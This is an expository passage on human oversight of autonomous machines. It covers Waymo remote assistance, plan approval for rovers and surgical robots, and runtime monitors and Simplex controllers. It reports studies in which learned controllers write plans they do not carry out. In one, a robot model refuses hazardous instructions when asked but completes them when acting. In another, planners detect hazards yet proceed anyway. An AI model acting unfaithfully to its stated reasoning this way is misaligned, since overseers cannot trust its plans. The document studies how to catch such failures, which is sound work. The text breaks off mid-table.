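A Waymo car in Austin, Texas, received a wrong answer of this kind on 12 January 2026, according to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Just before eight in the morning, in clear weather, a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and the two stop arms on its driver's side out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and remain stopped.

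The empty Waymo car was approaching the school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, who replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Nobody was hurt.

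The agent had enough time, because the car was standing still and could have stayed there. The NTSB's account does not describe the images, so it is less clear what the agent could see. Waymo's staff generally see camera feeds and sensor data, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes. The stop arms were on the side of the bus nearest the car, but three vehicles passed along the lane between them after the Waymo car had stopped, and one of them could have briefly hidden the signals.

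Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. An ordinary delay is an unlikely cause, because the arms were out when the car stopped and were still out when it passed. A frozen image or a badly chosen view is more plausible. The office also asked whether the agent had a US driving licence, but its concern about licences is mainly about Waymo's staff in the Philippines, and this agent was in Michigan.

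The wording of the question may have contributed. It combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were on, so "No" could refer to either. It was also phrased as a question of fact, but the car treated the reply as permission to go. An agent who did not know that could not foresee the effect of answering "No", so the approval would fail the third question of the test. Asking "May the car pass this bus now?" would at least have made the consequence clear.

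Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would reject unsafe advice, and his office cites the Austin case as a reason for doubt. The NTSB has not explained why the onboard check let the car proceed, but the companies' own descriptions suggest a reason. They mostly describe software that checks for an object in the proposed path. In Austin the path was clear, and the danger was that a child might step into it. Only the fact the software had asked about would have shown the answer to be wrong, and if the software lets the answer settle that fact, it has nothing left to check the answer against.

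A better check would treat the answer as evidence and combine it with the software's earlier estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software put the chance of active signals at 90 per cent and that agents misread such scenes 2 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a "No" lowers the odds from 9 to 1 to about 0.18 to 1, which leaves a chance of about 16 per cent that children are boarding. If the software had started at 50 per cent, the chance after a "No" would be 2 per cent. Either risk is far too high to take to save a minute, so the car should have stayed where it was. A second agent would help, though less than the arithmetic suggests if both were looking at the same poor image.

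Waymo had updated its cars' software for school buses in November 2025, two months before the event (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). A year later, regulators were examining whether that update had been adequate, according to Coglianese's *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

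### How many vehicles one person can serve

An assistant who answers well still has to be free when the question arrives. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple measure of this in 2003, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They called it fan-out, meaning the number of robots that one person can keep working:

*Fan-out* = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. If a delivery robot can travel for 10 minutes between questions and each question takes 30 seconds, one person can serve 21 robots.

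The formula assumes that the robots take turns. In practice, two may need help at once, so one must wait. Missy Cummings and colleagues later added this waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. If each delivery robot also waited 30 seconds, the fan-out would drop from 21 to 11.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Assuming each answer takes 20 seconds, 70 agents could handle 3.5 requests a second, enough to give each vehicle one answer roughly every 14 minutes. The real figure depends on how many vehicles are on the road and how many of the agents are certified for a given question.

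A large pool of agents copes well with ordinary variation, but a service that has run smoothly for hours as demand rises can deteriorate within minutes. If requests arrive at random and use 90 per cent of the pool's capacity, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of less than a second. At 98 per cent, the wait is about 11 seconds. Above 100 per cent, the queue keeps growing. Four requests a second is only 14 per cent more than 70 agents can answer, but it adds 30 unanswered requests to the queue every minute. After ten minutes, 300 vehicles are waiting and a new request takes almost a minute and a half to reach an agent.

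In reality the queue eventually stops growing, because a vehicle that is waiting for an answer sends no new questions. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles each need a new answer 120 seconds after receiving the last one. At 3.5 answers a second, the agents take 286 seconds to answer each vehicle once. In that time, a vehicle drives for 120 seconds, has an agent's attention for 20, and waits in the queue for the other 146. About 580 of the 1,000 vehicles are therefore standing still at any moment.

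The next table shows how much different remedies would shorten the wait. The figures are for evenly spaced requests, so real waits would be somewhat longer.

| Arrangement | Average wait for an agent |
|---|---|
| 1,000 vehicles, 70 agents, 20 s per answer, next question after 120 s | 146 s |
| Same, but the next question comes after 240 s | 26 s |
| Same as the first row, but each answer takes 10 s | 13 s |
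| Same as the first row, but with 140 agents | 3 s |
| Same as the first row, but with 490 vehicles | None |

Hurrying the agents seems almost as effective as doubling their number, and it costs far less. But it gives them less time to judge each situation, and the Austin agent answered quickly and was wrong. Having each vehicle ask less often doesn't shorten the time for each answer, but the software must be able to operate safely without the answers it no longer gets.

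### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that it could go, and waited at the junction for the reply.

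According to Waymo's filing, the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours, although some traffic signals were dark from noon. At about 5 p.m., requests began to run well above the usual level, and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its taxi service at 5.55 p.m. The slowdown is consistent with a queue in which demand exceeds capacity, but Waymo has not published the request counts or waiting times that would confirm this.

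The 829 cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the area, about two per car. Some later accounts misreported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo pointed out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers. In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to collect it.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of the blackout. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. One public transport vehicle lost 41 minutes. The city's records were incomplete because staff were dealing with the emergency, and the blackout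 itself caused much of the congestion.

Emergency workers at the scene could see what was wrong, but they had to phone Waymo to have a car moved, and their calls went into a second queue. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called the company's emergency line 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The same event had overloaded both the agents who handled requests from the cars and the staff who took calls from the city. In at least four incidents, emergency workers moved cars themselves.

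Most of the city's reports of trouble date from between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service was suspended. Cars on their way to a depot or parking place probably still had to cross dark junctions, and each crossing could produce another question.

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the problems began. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith had suggested other possible causes, including a loss of mobile communications and cars that rejected every suggestion from the staff. He also pointed out that stationary robotaxis were blocking each other, which simple queue calculations leave out. An agent might answer the car at the back first, and that car would still be unable to move.

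Waymo's explanation supports the view that the threshold for asking was out of date. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and later acknowledged that it needed to adapt them to its present scale. The requests were a small burden when a few cars met one broken traffic light, but a large one when hundreds of cars met thousands. The cars were also unsure for the same reason, so the agents were in effect answering the same question repeatedly.

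### What Waymo changed

The most important change is that Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more information and reduces the number of repeated requests they send. One decision about the region replaces many separate confirmations at its junctions. The person making that decision has more time and a wider view than an agent looking at a single junction, but does not see any of the junctions, and a mistake would affect every car in the region.

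Waymo also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act before the queue builds up. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo's representatives apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and described further changes, including more training for emergency-line staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. They would not disclose the ratio of remote staff to vehicles, how long the stopped cars had blocked the streets, or when the company would have more capacity.

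Faster answers will not help in every emergency. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that during a shooting in Austin, a police officer got into a Waymo car and drove it out of the way. People at the scene need a way to move a vehicle without having to reach its operator.

California has since allowed Waymo to expand. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the company's updated passenger safety plan in August, after staff had asked for its procedures for major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency, citing the blackout, had objected that stopped cars could block its trams. The commission's staff ruled that the objection was outside the application's scope because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for how safely the cars drive.

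Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If the company still had 70 agents on duty and each answer took 20 seconds, each vehicle could get one answer every 21 minutes, compared with every 14 minutes in February. That may be ample on a normal day if the cars now ask less often. A regulator considering a larger fleet should ask how many requests the company can answer when every car in a city is unsure about the same thing, and where the cars will wait if it cannot answer them all.

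## Approving a plan before the machine moves

With plan approval, a person accepts a specific route or sequence of actions while the machine is standing still, and the machine then carries it out. One decision can cover minutes or hours of movement, whereas a remote assistant answers one question at a time.

The drawback is that the situation may change after the person approves the plan. An aisle that was empty when a supervisor approved a route may be full of people when the robot gets there. A plan therefore has to include the conditions that invalidate its approval.

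### What an approvable plan contains

Suppose a warehouse robot has to take a pallet past people at packing benches. The table shows a plan, with invented figures, that a supervisor could reasonably approve.

| Part of the plan | What the supervisor approves |
|---|---|
| Goal | Take pallet 12 from bay 4 to loading door 2 |
| Route and steps | Lift the pallet, drive down aisle C, pass the benches, set the pallet down at the door |
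| Assumptions | The load weighs at most 600 kg, the floor is dry, and aisle C is closed to people on foot |
| Permitted deviation | Up to 0.2 m to either side of the line; up to 1 m/s, or 0.3 m/s beside the benches; stopping at any point |
| Expiry | 10.30, when the aisle reopens |
| Events that void the plan | A false assumption, a blocked route, a new load or destination, or a fault in the brakes or sensors |

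The supervisor should picture the worst movement the plan permits, but the permitted deviation is easy to overlook because the screen usually shows a single line. If the aisle is 3 metres wide and the loaded robot is 1.2 metres wide, a robot on the centre line leaves 0.9 metres on each side. A deviation of 0.5 metres would leave only 0.4 metres on one side, which is too narrow for a person to stand in safely.

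Somebody or something also has to check each assumption. The robot can weigh the load when lifting it, but may be unable to detect a wet floor. An assumption that the machine cannot check needs either a short expiry or a named person to report changes.

### Which changes need a new approval

A change needs a new approval if it could have altered the supervisor's answer. The next table applies this rule to the pallet.

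| What happens | New approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A worker steps in front of the robot, which stops until the way is clear | No | The plan allows stopping |
| A box sticks out into the aisle, and the robot passes it by moving 0.1 m to the side | No | The movement is within the permitted deviation |
| A fallen rack blocks aisle C, and the only other route runs between the benches | Yes | The supervisor never considered the people on that route |
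| The load turns out to weigh 750 kg | Yes | The robot may need more room to stop |
| A manager changes the destination to door 3, further along the same aisle | Yes | The goal has changed, and the supervisor has not checked the extra stretch |
| The robot waits so long for a worker that it is now 10.35 | Yes | The plan has expired |
| The robot receives new control software before it starts | Yes | The same plan may now produce different movements |

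The supervisor will spend the day approving trivial changes if these rules are too sensitive, and the approval will cover situations nobody thought about if they are too loose. The designer also has to decide what the robot does once its plan is void. Stopping is easy in an empty aisle but harder with a pallet half off the rack, so the plan needs a safe way to stop during each step.

### How people plan a Mars rover's drive

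Mars rover operators have to rely on plan approval. Mars is about 225 million kilometres from Earth on average, so a radio signal takes 12.5 minutes to travel between them. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that this lag makes it impossible to drive a rover by joystick.

The delay was longer than average in December 2025, when the signal travelled 362 million kilometres and took 20 minutes each way. On 10 December, the Perseverance rover covered 246 metres in two and a half hours. At that average speed, it would have travelled about 66 metres in the 40 minutes between sending a picture of a hazard and receiving an order to stop.

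The team therefore settles the route in advance, in a cycle that it repeats for each drive:

1. Planners study images from orbit and from the rover, along with data on the rover's condition.
2. They lay out waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. At each one, the rover takes up a new set of instructions.
3. They run the commands through a simulation, which the mission uses every day.
4. Engineers review the result and correct the route.
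5. NASA's Deep Space Network, a system of large radio antennas, sends the plan to Mars.
6. The rover drives, and the team sees the results only afterwards.

The rover may choose its own path between waypoints. Its AutoNav software compares possible paths and steers round obstacles, but it only has the view from the rover's position and cannot plan far ahead. For the 10 December drive, the team approved the waypoints and a way of travelling between them, but not the exact path. An annotated NASA image shows the planned and actual routes of that drive as separate lines.

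After a drive, planners can use a tool to replay the rover's choices and see why it took one path rather than another, according to NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*. This review is the learning role in Sheridan's list, and it helps planners predict how the rover will follow their next waypoints.

### The first drives planned by AI

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance made the first drives on another planet that a generative AI model had planned, covering 210 metres and then 246. The model, Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, used orbital images and slope data to join ten-metre segments into a path, then criticised and revised its own waypoints.

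Before the plan left Earth, JPL ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and looked for hazards along the route. Engineers then reviewed the route and divided one part of it more finely, because ground-level pictures that the model had not seen showed them the sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly.

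NASA JPL says the AI created the route without input from human route planners. That can be true only of the draft, since the rover drivers changed it. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in saying so, calls their changes minor, but even a minor change can matter. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

The review was useful because the drivers had evidence that the planner lacked. If they had looked only at the same orbital images, they might well have missed the ripples too. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve planning time and allow more drives. Each additional drive will also need a review, so faster planning could put the reviewers under pressure.

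### A suturing plan that lasts until the tissue moves

Soft tissue moves during an operation, so a surgical plan can go out of date within a minute. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which sews two ends of bowel together through small openings in the abdomen, has a precise rule for this. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of STAR on pigs.

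The surgical robot STAR waits for a pause in the patient's breathing, images the tissue and generates two stitching plans. It discards any plan in which it predicts its tool will hit the tissue. The operator chooses between evenly spaced stitches and a version with extra stitches in the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent. After each stitch, STAR images the tissue again. If the tissue has moved more than 3 millimetres from its position in the plan, the robot prompts the operator to start a new plan and approve it. Otherwise, it suggests continuing with the old one. The planned gap between stitches was also 3 millimetres, so the limit allows an error of up to one stitch spacing.

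Saeidi and colleagues first tested STAR on five samples of artificial bowel. It placed 83 per cent of 118 stitches correctly at the first attempt, and the operator adjusted the robot's position for the rest. STAR took an average of 55 minutes per sample, compared with 32 for surgeons using a remotely controlled robot. Planning and supervision took up almost 20 of STAR's 55 minutes, or about 50 seconds per stitch. Without them, STAR would have been nearly as fast as the surgeons.

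In the trial on four live pigs, the team also required the operator to approve the firing of the needle and fine-tune the robot's starting position. STAR placed only 66 per cent of 86 stitches correctly at the first attempt, because living tissue moved more and was harder to reach. A surgeon operating by hand on a fifth pig managed 57 per cent, but one animal is too few for a fair comparison.

A week later, the researchers tested how much pressure each join could hold. Two of STAR's four joins held the maximum test pressure, as the surgeon's did, but the other two failed at a fifth of that pressure or less. An operator can see the spacing of the stitches in a plan, but not how well the join will hold.

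### A surgical robot that accepts spoken corrections

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learned from recordings of people operating a da Vinci surgical robot and makes no stitching plan for anyone to approve. One model chooses the next step and puts it into words, such as an instruction to grasp the gallbladder. A second model turns those words and camera images into movement. If a grasp misses, the first model gives a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me".

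The trial covered the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal, on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. The system completed all eight without a person correcting it, although people loaded the clips and changed the tools. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A system that failed three times in ten would still complete all eight in about one in 17 such trials. The trial also did not include bleeding or breathing.

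The robot can respond to spoken commands and corrections, according to The Robot Report. The eight successful operations don't show how well this works, because nobody intervened in them. The first model issues a new instruction every three seconds, according to the summary in *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. A person needs much of that time to notice an error and speak, so a correction may come late. That does little harm if the gripper has missed its target, because the robot can try again, but it can't undo a cut. A safer arrangement would let the robot grasp and reposition by itself but require consent before each cut.

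### Delegating with a playbook

A supervisor who has to study every plan from the beginning can review only a few. In *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007), Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a remedy based on how people delegate to each other. The supervisor and the machine share a model of the tasks, arranged from broad goals down to detailed steps, and the supervisor can delegate at any level.

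Miller calls such an interface Playbook, a name taken from team sports. A captain calls a play that everyone has practised, and each player knows the goal and the range of acceptable moves. In the warehouse, a supervisor might call "clear bay 4" and leave the rest to the robots. On a busy morning, the supervisor might also specify the aisle, the order of the pallets and a lower speed.

In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005), people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, individual waypoints or both. The paper reports that the flexible interface improved performance.

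Plays make approval easier because the supervisor already knows how the standard version goes and needs to check only what is different this time. They work less well when no play fits, since a busy supervisor may call the nearest one anyway. They also depend on the machine performing a play much the same way each time, which a learned controller may not do.

### Why a readable plan may not determine the movement

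Many learned controllers write out a plan in words before the machine moves. A person can easily review the plan, but a separate part of the model usually produces the movement. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to control a simulated robot arm. Its written plans were 100 per cent accurate on familiar tasks, and most of its failures came from movements that did not carry out the plan. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm picked up the cream cheese.

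Driving models can also produce a path that doesn't match their stated reasons. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tested models that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, name it and then produce a path. Across about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, the path matched the justification 43 per cent of the time for a model trained only to imitate examples. Further training for accurate driving raised this to 59 per cent, and training that rewarded consistency raised it to 71 per cent. Even at that rate, a person who approved the justification would have approved something that didn't match the path 29 per cent of the time.

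Another AI model, Gemini, made these judgments. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of a sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but its errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The researchers also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. In one, a model wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up. The best model recognised the hazard and responded consistently in only 7.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo, an existing driving model. The test is weak evidence about which model is better, because the difference is only about two scenes and none of the models had trained on artificial images. Foutter and colleagues point out that words and movement can agree even if the words did not help produce the movement.

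A model's stated caution may have no effect on what it does. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a robot-controlling model refused none of 15 hazardous instructions while it was acting, and completed the harmful action in four trials. In one trial it wrote that it should make sure no cats were near a chocolate platter, but it never checked. When asked about the same 15 instructions before the first movement, it declined them all, and it accepted all 15 harmless instructions. The experiment is small, but it supports asking the model separately about an instruction before the robot moves.

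### Checking the movement as well as the words

Wu and colleagues' remedy is software that generates up to ten candidate movements, simulates each one and uses a second model to check whether the result fulfils the written plan. The robot carries out the first candidate that passes. This raised success on familiar tasks to between 94 and 97 per cent. When the researchers changed the camera angle and background, success fell to 45 per cent, but was still at least 17 points higher than with the alternatives.

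These tests ran entirely in simulation, where the software could predict each outcome with a copy of the same simulated world. A real robot would need a model of its surroundings, and that model would sometimes be wrong. The checker also received only an initial image and the predicted final one. It could confirm that the soup ended up in the basket, but not that the arm had avoided a glass on the way.

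Other software checks the written plan. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), one language model criticises a plan and another revises it. *VerifyLLM* (2025) examined plans that five small language models wrote for 71 instructions, and found that each plan left out 10 or 11 necessary actions on average, including safety checks. Today's large models should do better, but omissions are a particular problem for human reviewers because they see only the steps that are in the plan.

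A plan can also identify a danger without including any action to deal with it. In *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), some planners detected the hazard to a person in every run of a fruit-cutting task but went ahead without asking for help. Another planned to move an object out of harm's way but left out the step of picking it up. A reviewer should therefore check that the plan includes the steps to deal with each hazard.

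### How well people spot a faulty plan

A preview shows the reviewer the planned movement itself. With *ERUPT* (2025), a person wearing a headset drags a virtual robot arm to its goal, walks around the planned motion to inspect it, and sends it to the real arm. The person can also place virtual obstacles to keep the arm out of part of the room. *ROS2MR* (2026) connects similar previews to widely used robot software.

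Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) measured how much a preview helps by asking 32 people whether each of 14 robot arm movements would hit blocks on a table (*Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*).

| What people used | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| A headset showing the planned movement over the real table | 76% |
| A monitor showing the planned movement | 66% |
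| No preview; they watched the arm move and could press stop | 60% |

The headset was clearly better than the monitor or no preview, and people using it took about 4.5 seconds per movement, compared with 12 at the monitor. The difference between the monitor and no preview was small enough to be due to chance. Everyone did the no-preview test first, so practice may have improved the later results.

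Even with the headset, people were wrong almost a quarter of the time. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 plans are faulty and that a reviewer is 76 per cent accurate on both faulty and sound plans. The reviewer catches about 8 of the faulty plans but also rejects about 238 sound ones. Few companies would tolerate so many false rejections for long. Software can calculate whether an arm will hit a block, so a reviewer is more useful watching for hazards the software has no data on, such as a colleague about to reach across the table.

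*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people working with AI assistants on everyday computer tasks, found that involving people in planning could make a plan worse. Involving them during execution clearly helped in only one task, where they could correct the assistant's choice of the wrong itinerary. Robots may differ, but in either setting a reviewer must be able to recognise the error and correct it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced programmers already treat an AI agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and the driving results show how risky that habit would be with a robot.

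### When plans go out of date too quickly

Plan approval gives a person more time than any arrangement discussed so far, but the time is useful only if the plan is still valid when it runs out. Suppose events that void a plan occur at random, once every *T* minutes on average. If a plan takes one minute to review and two to carry out, the chance that it stays valid throughout is e^(−3/*T*). For the table, we assume that the robot has to start again with a new plan each time one is voided.

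| Average time between voiding events | Chance that a plan survives | Plans needed per completed job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 1.1 |
| 10 minutes | 74% | 1.3 |
| 5 minutes | 55% | 1.8 |
| 1 minute | 5% | 20 |

Shorter plans help a little. If the supervisor in the last row split the job into six 20-second stages and reviewed each for 10 seconds, the job would need about 10 approvals instead of 20. But each review would be brief, and the supervisor would be close to approving individual movements again.

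Plan approval works well for Mars rovers because the rocks around them don't move while people study them. Reviewers have hours, good pictures and a simulation, and they can reject a plan by not sending it. After they send it, a command to stop takes 20 minutes to reach the rover. A warehouse supervisor can still press stop after approving a plan, but only if someone is watching the machine.

With a learned controller, the hardest part of the test to pass is foreseeing the result. A written plan is not a reliable enough guide to how the robot will move, so the supervisor needs a preview or simulation made with the same software that will run on the robot. In a busy aisle, even an accurate preview may be out of date before the robot reaches the benches. There, the supervisor would do better to approve limits on how fast the robot may go and how close it may come to people, and let it choose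 its own route.

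## Approving limits within which the machine acts alone

A supervisor can also approve an envelope, a set of measurable limits on things such as speed, force, area and distance from people. The machine may take any action within those limits without further approval. Software called a runtime monitor checks the machine against the envelope as it runs, and slows, corrects or stops it before it crosses a limit.

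Approving limits suits the busy aisle, where plans go out of date too quickly, because a limit such as half a metre from people applies wherever they stand. A supervisor can take a week to choose the limit, and the monitor then enforces it within milliseconds. However, the approval covers every movement the limits permit, including ones nobody anticipated.

### What an envelope has to specify

A limit includes more than a number. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robots, lists what designers should settle for each condition a monitor checks: the assumption behind it, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. The table applies most of this list to the warehouse robot from the previous section, using invented figures.

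| Limit | How the robot measures it | What it does near the limit | Who may change the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 m/s | Wheel sensors, 100 times a second | Brakes | Safety engineer |
| At least 0.5 m from people | Laser scanner, 20 times a second | Slows, then stops | Safety engineer |
| Aisles B to D only | Position on its map, 10 times a second | Stops before the boundary | Shift supervisor |
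| Load of at most 600 kg | Scales in the forks, at each lift | Puts the load down | Safety engineer |

If the robot needs to leave its approved aisles, it can send a request to a person, as a driverless car does to a remote assistant. The deadline for each response matters because a monitor must detect a problem while the machine can still avoid it.

### A trusted controller in reserve

Engineers often enforce limits with an arrangement called the Simplex architecture, which pairs two controllers. One is capable but untrusted, such as a learned controller that does the job well but that nobody can prove safe. The other may only be able to brake or return to a safe position, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor and a switch decide which of them controls the machine:

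1. The capable controller proposes its next command.
2. The monitor calculates where that command would take the machine by the time of the next check.
3. It works out whether the trusted controller could still keep the machine within its limits from there.
4. If so, the command goes through unchanged.
5. If not, the switch hands control to the trusted controller, which brings the machine to a safe state.
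6. The capable controller gets control back when a set condition is met, or after a person has looked into the problem.

The third step separates Simplex from a simple alarm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, in which the machine is within its limits now, from recoverable states, from which the trusted controller can keep it within those limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not hit anything yet but which no controller can keep from crashing.

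A robot travelling at 2 m/s towards the edge of its permitted area needs 1 metre to stop if it can brake at 2 m/s². If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can cover another 0.2 metres before the next check, so the switch has to act once the robot is less than 1.2 metres from the edge. If the switch acted only when the robot reached the edge, the robot would stop a metre outside.

The monitor doesn't need to know how the capable controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to verify the safety mechanism again whenever that controller changes, which is a great advantage with learned controllers. They add that the mechanism is meant to increase confidence in safety, but that designers still need some confidence in the capable controller.

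According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the guarantee holds only if the trusted controller and the switching logic run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. Some machines also lack a controller simple enough to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks made while the machine runs can replace the advance proof. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

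### A speed limit that falls with distance

Switching can be abrupt. Passengers notice when a car's only intervention is to brake as hard as it can, and rapid switching back and forth wears out motors. A control barrier function avoids this by restricting the machine gradually as it nears a limit.

The designer chooses a quantity *h* that is positive inside the limit and zero at its edge. For a robot that must keep a minimum distance from a person, *h* is the present distance minus the minimum. The rule is that *h* may not shrink faster than in proportion to its own size:

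h′(t) ≥ −α·h(t)

If the robot approaches at speed *v*, *h* shrinks at the rate *v*, so the rule becomes *v* ≤ α*h*. Suppose the person is 2 metres away, the minimum distance is 0.5 metres and α is 1 per second. Then *h* is 1.5 metres and the robot may approach at up to 1.5 m/s.

| Distance to the person | *h* | Top approach speed, α = 1 per second | Top approach speed, α = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
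| 3 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m/s | 5.0 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s | 3.0 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that always approaches as fast as the rule allows slows down as it gets closer. If it starts 2 metres away with α set to 1, *h* falls to 0.55 metres after one second and 0.20 metres after two. In theory, the robot never reaches the minimum distance.

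Choosing α is a safety decision because it determines how hard the robot must brake. A robot that follows the limit exactly must decelerate at α²*h*. At 2 metres, that is 1.5 m/s² if α is 1 and 6 m/s² if α is 2. If the robot can brake at no more than 2 m/s², α can be at most about 1.15 at that distance. With a higher α, the monitor would calculate a limit that the robot cannot obey.

The limit also applies to the speed at which the gap closes, whether the robot or the person is moving. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s. If the person runs at 2 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.5 m/s, and if there is a wall behind it, no command satisfies the rule. Whoever approves the minimum distance should therefore ask what assumptions about people's movement were used to set it.

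### Limits tested on a fighter jet

In September 2024, the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a system of this kind on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues describe the tests in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). Their software, Guardrails, repeatedly calculates whether a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state would stay within the limits. As the margin shrinks, it mixes more of that manoeuvre into the pilot's commands.

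The untrusted controller in these tests was a human pilot, who had instructions to break the limits and tried to fly through a floor at 18,700 feet (5,700 metres), a ceiling at 22,700 feet (6,900 metres) and a boundary on the map. In one test the pilot spent about 25 seconds commanding rolls towards the forbidden airspace while the software kept the aircraft flying parallel to it. Guardrails completed all 14 test points, and the aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden area.

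The software did not hold every limit exactly. It restricted the load on the aircraft and pilot to between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured load went over by fractions of a g. This happened because the software limited the command, and the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the software's simplified model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as the pilot and the software pushed in opposite directions. Singletary and colleagues could have damped this by giving the software more authority, but chose to leave more to the pilot.

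Someone approving a limit should ask how far the machine overshoots it in tests. If a load of 4 g must not occur, the limit set in the software has to be below 4 g by at least the overshoot.

### How far a robot arm must stay from a person

Factories use a similar calculation. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, had a new edition in 2025 that took in earlier guidance on robots working near people. Under one of its methods, speed and separation monitoring, the arm must begin to stop if a person comes closer than a protective distance. That distance adds up everything that could close the gap before the arm is still:

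*S* = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*

*S*ₕ is how far the person can move while the robot reacts and stops. *S*ᵣ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and *S*ₛ is its stopping distance. *C* is how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and *Z* allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

The arm in the time-budget example moves at 1 m/s and can stop within 10 centimetres, which takes 0.2 seconds of steady braking. Suppose its control system needs another 0.1 seconds to react. If the person's speed isn't measured, it is usually assumed to be a walking pace of 1.6 m/s. The last two terms are invented but plausible.

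| Part of the distance | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s, same braking |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 48 cm | 24 cm |
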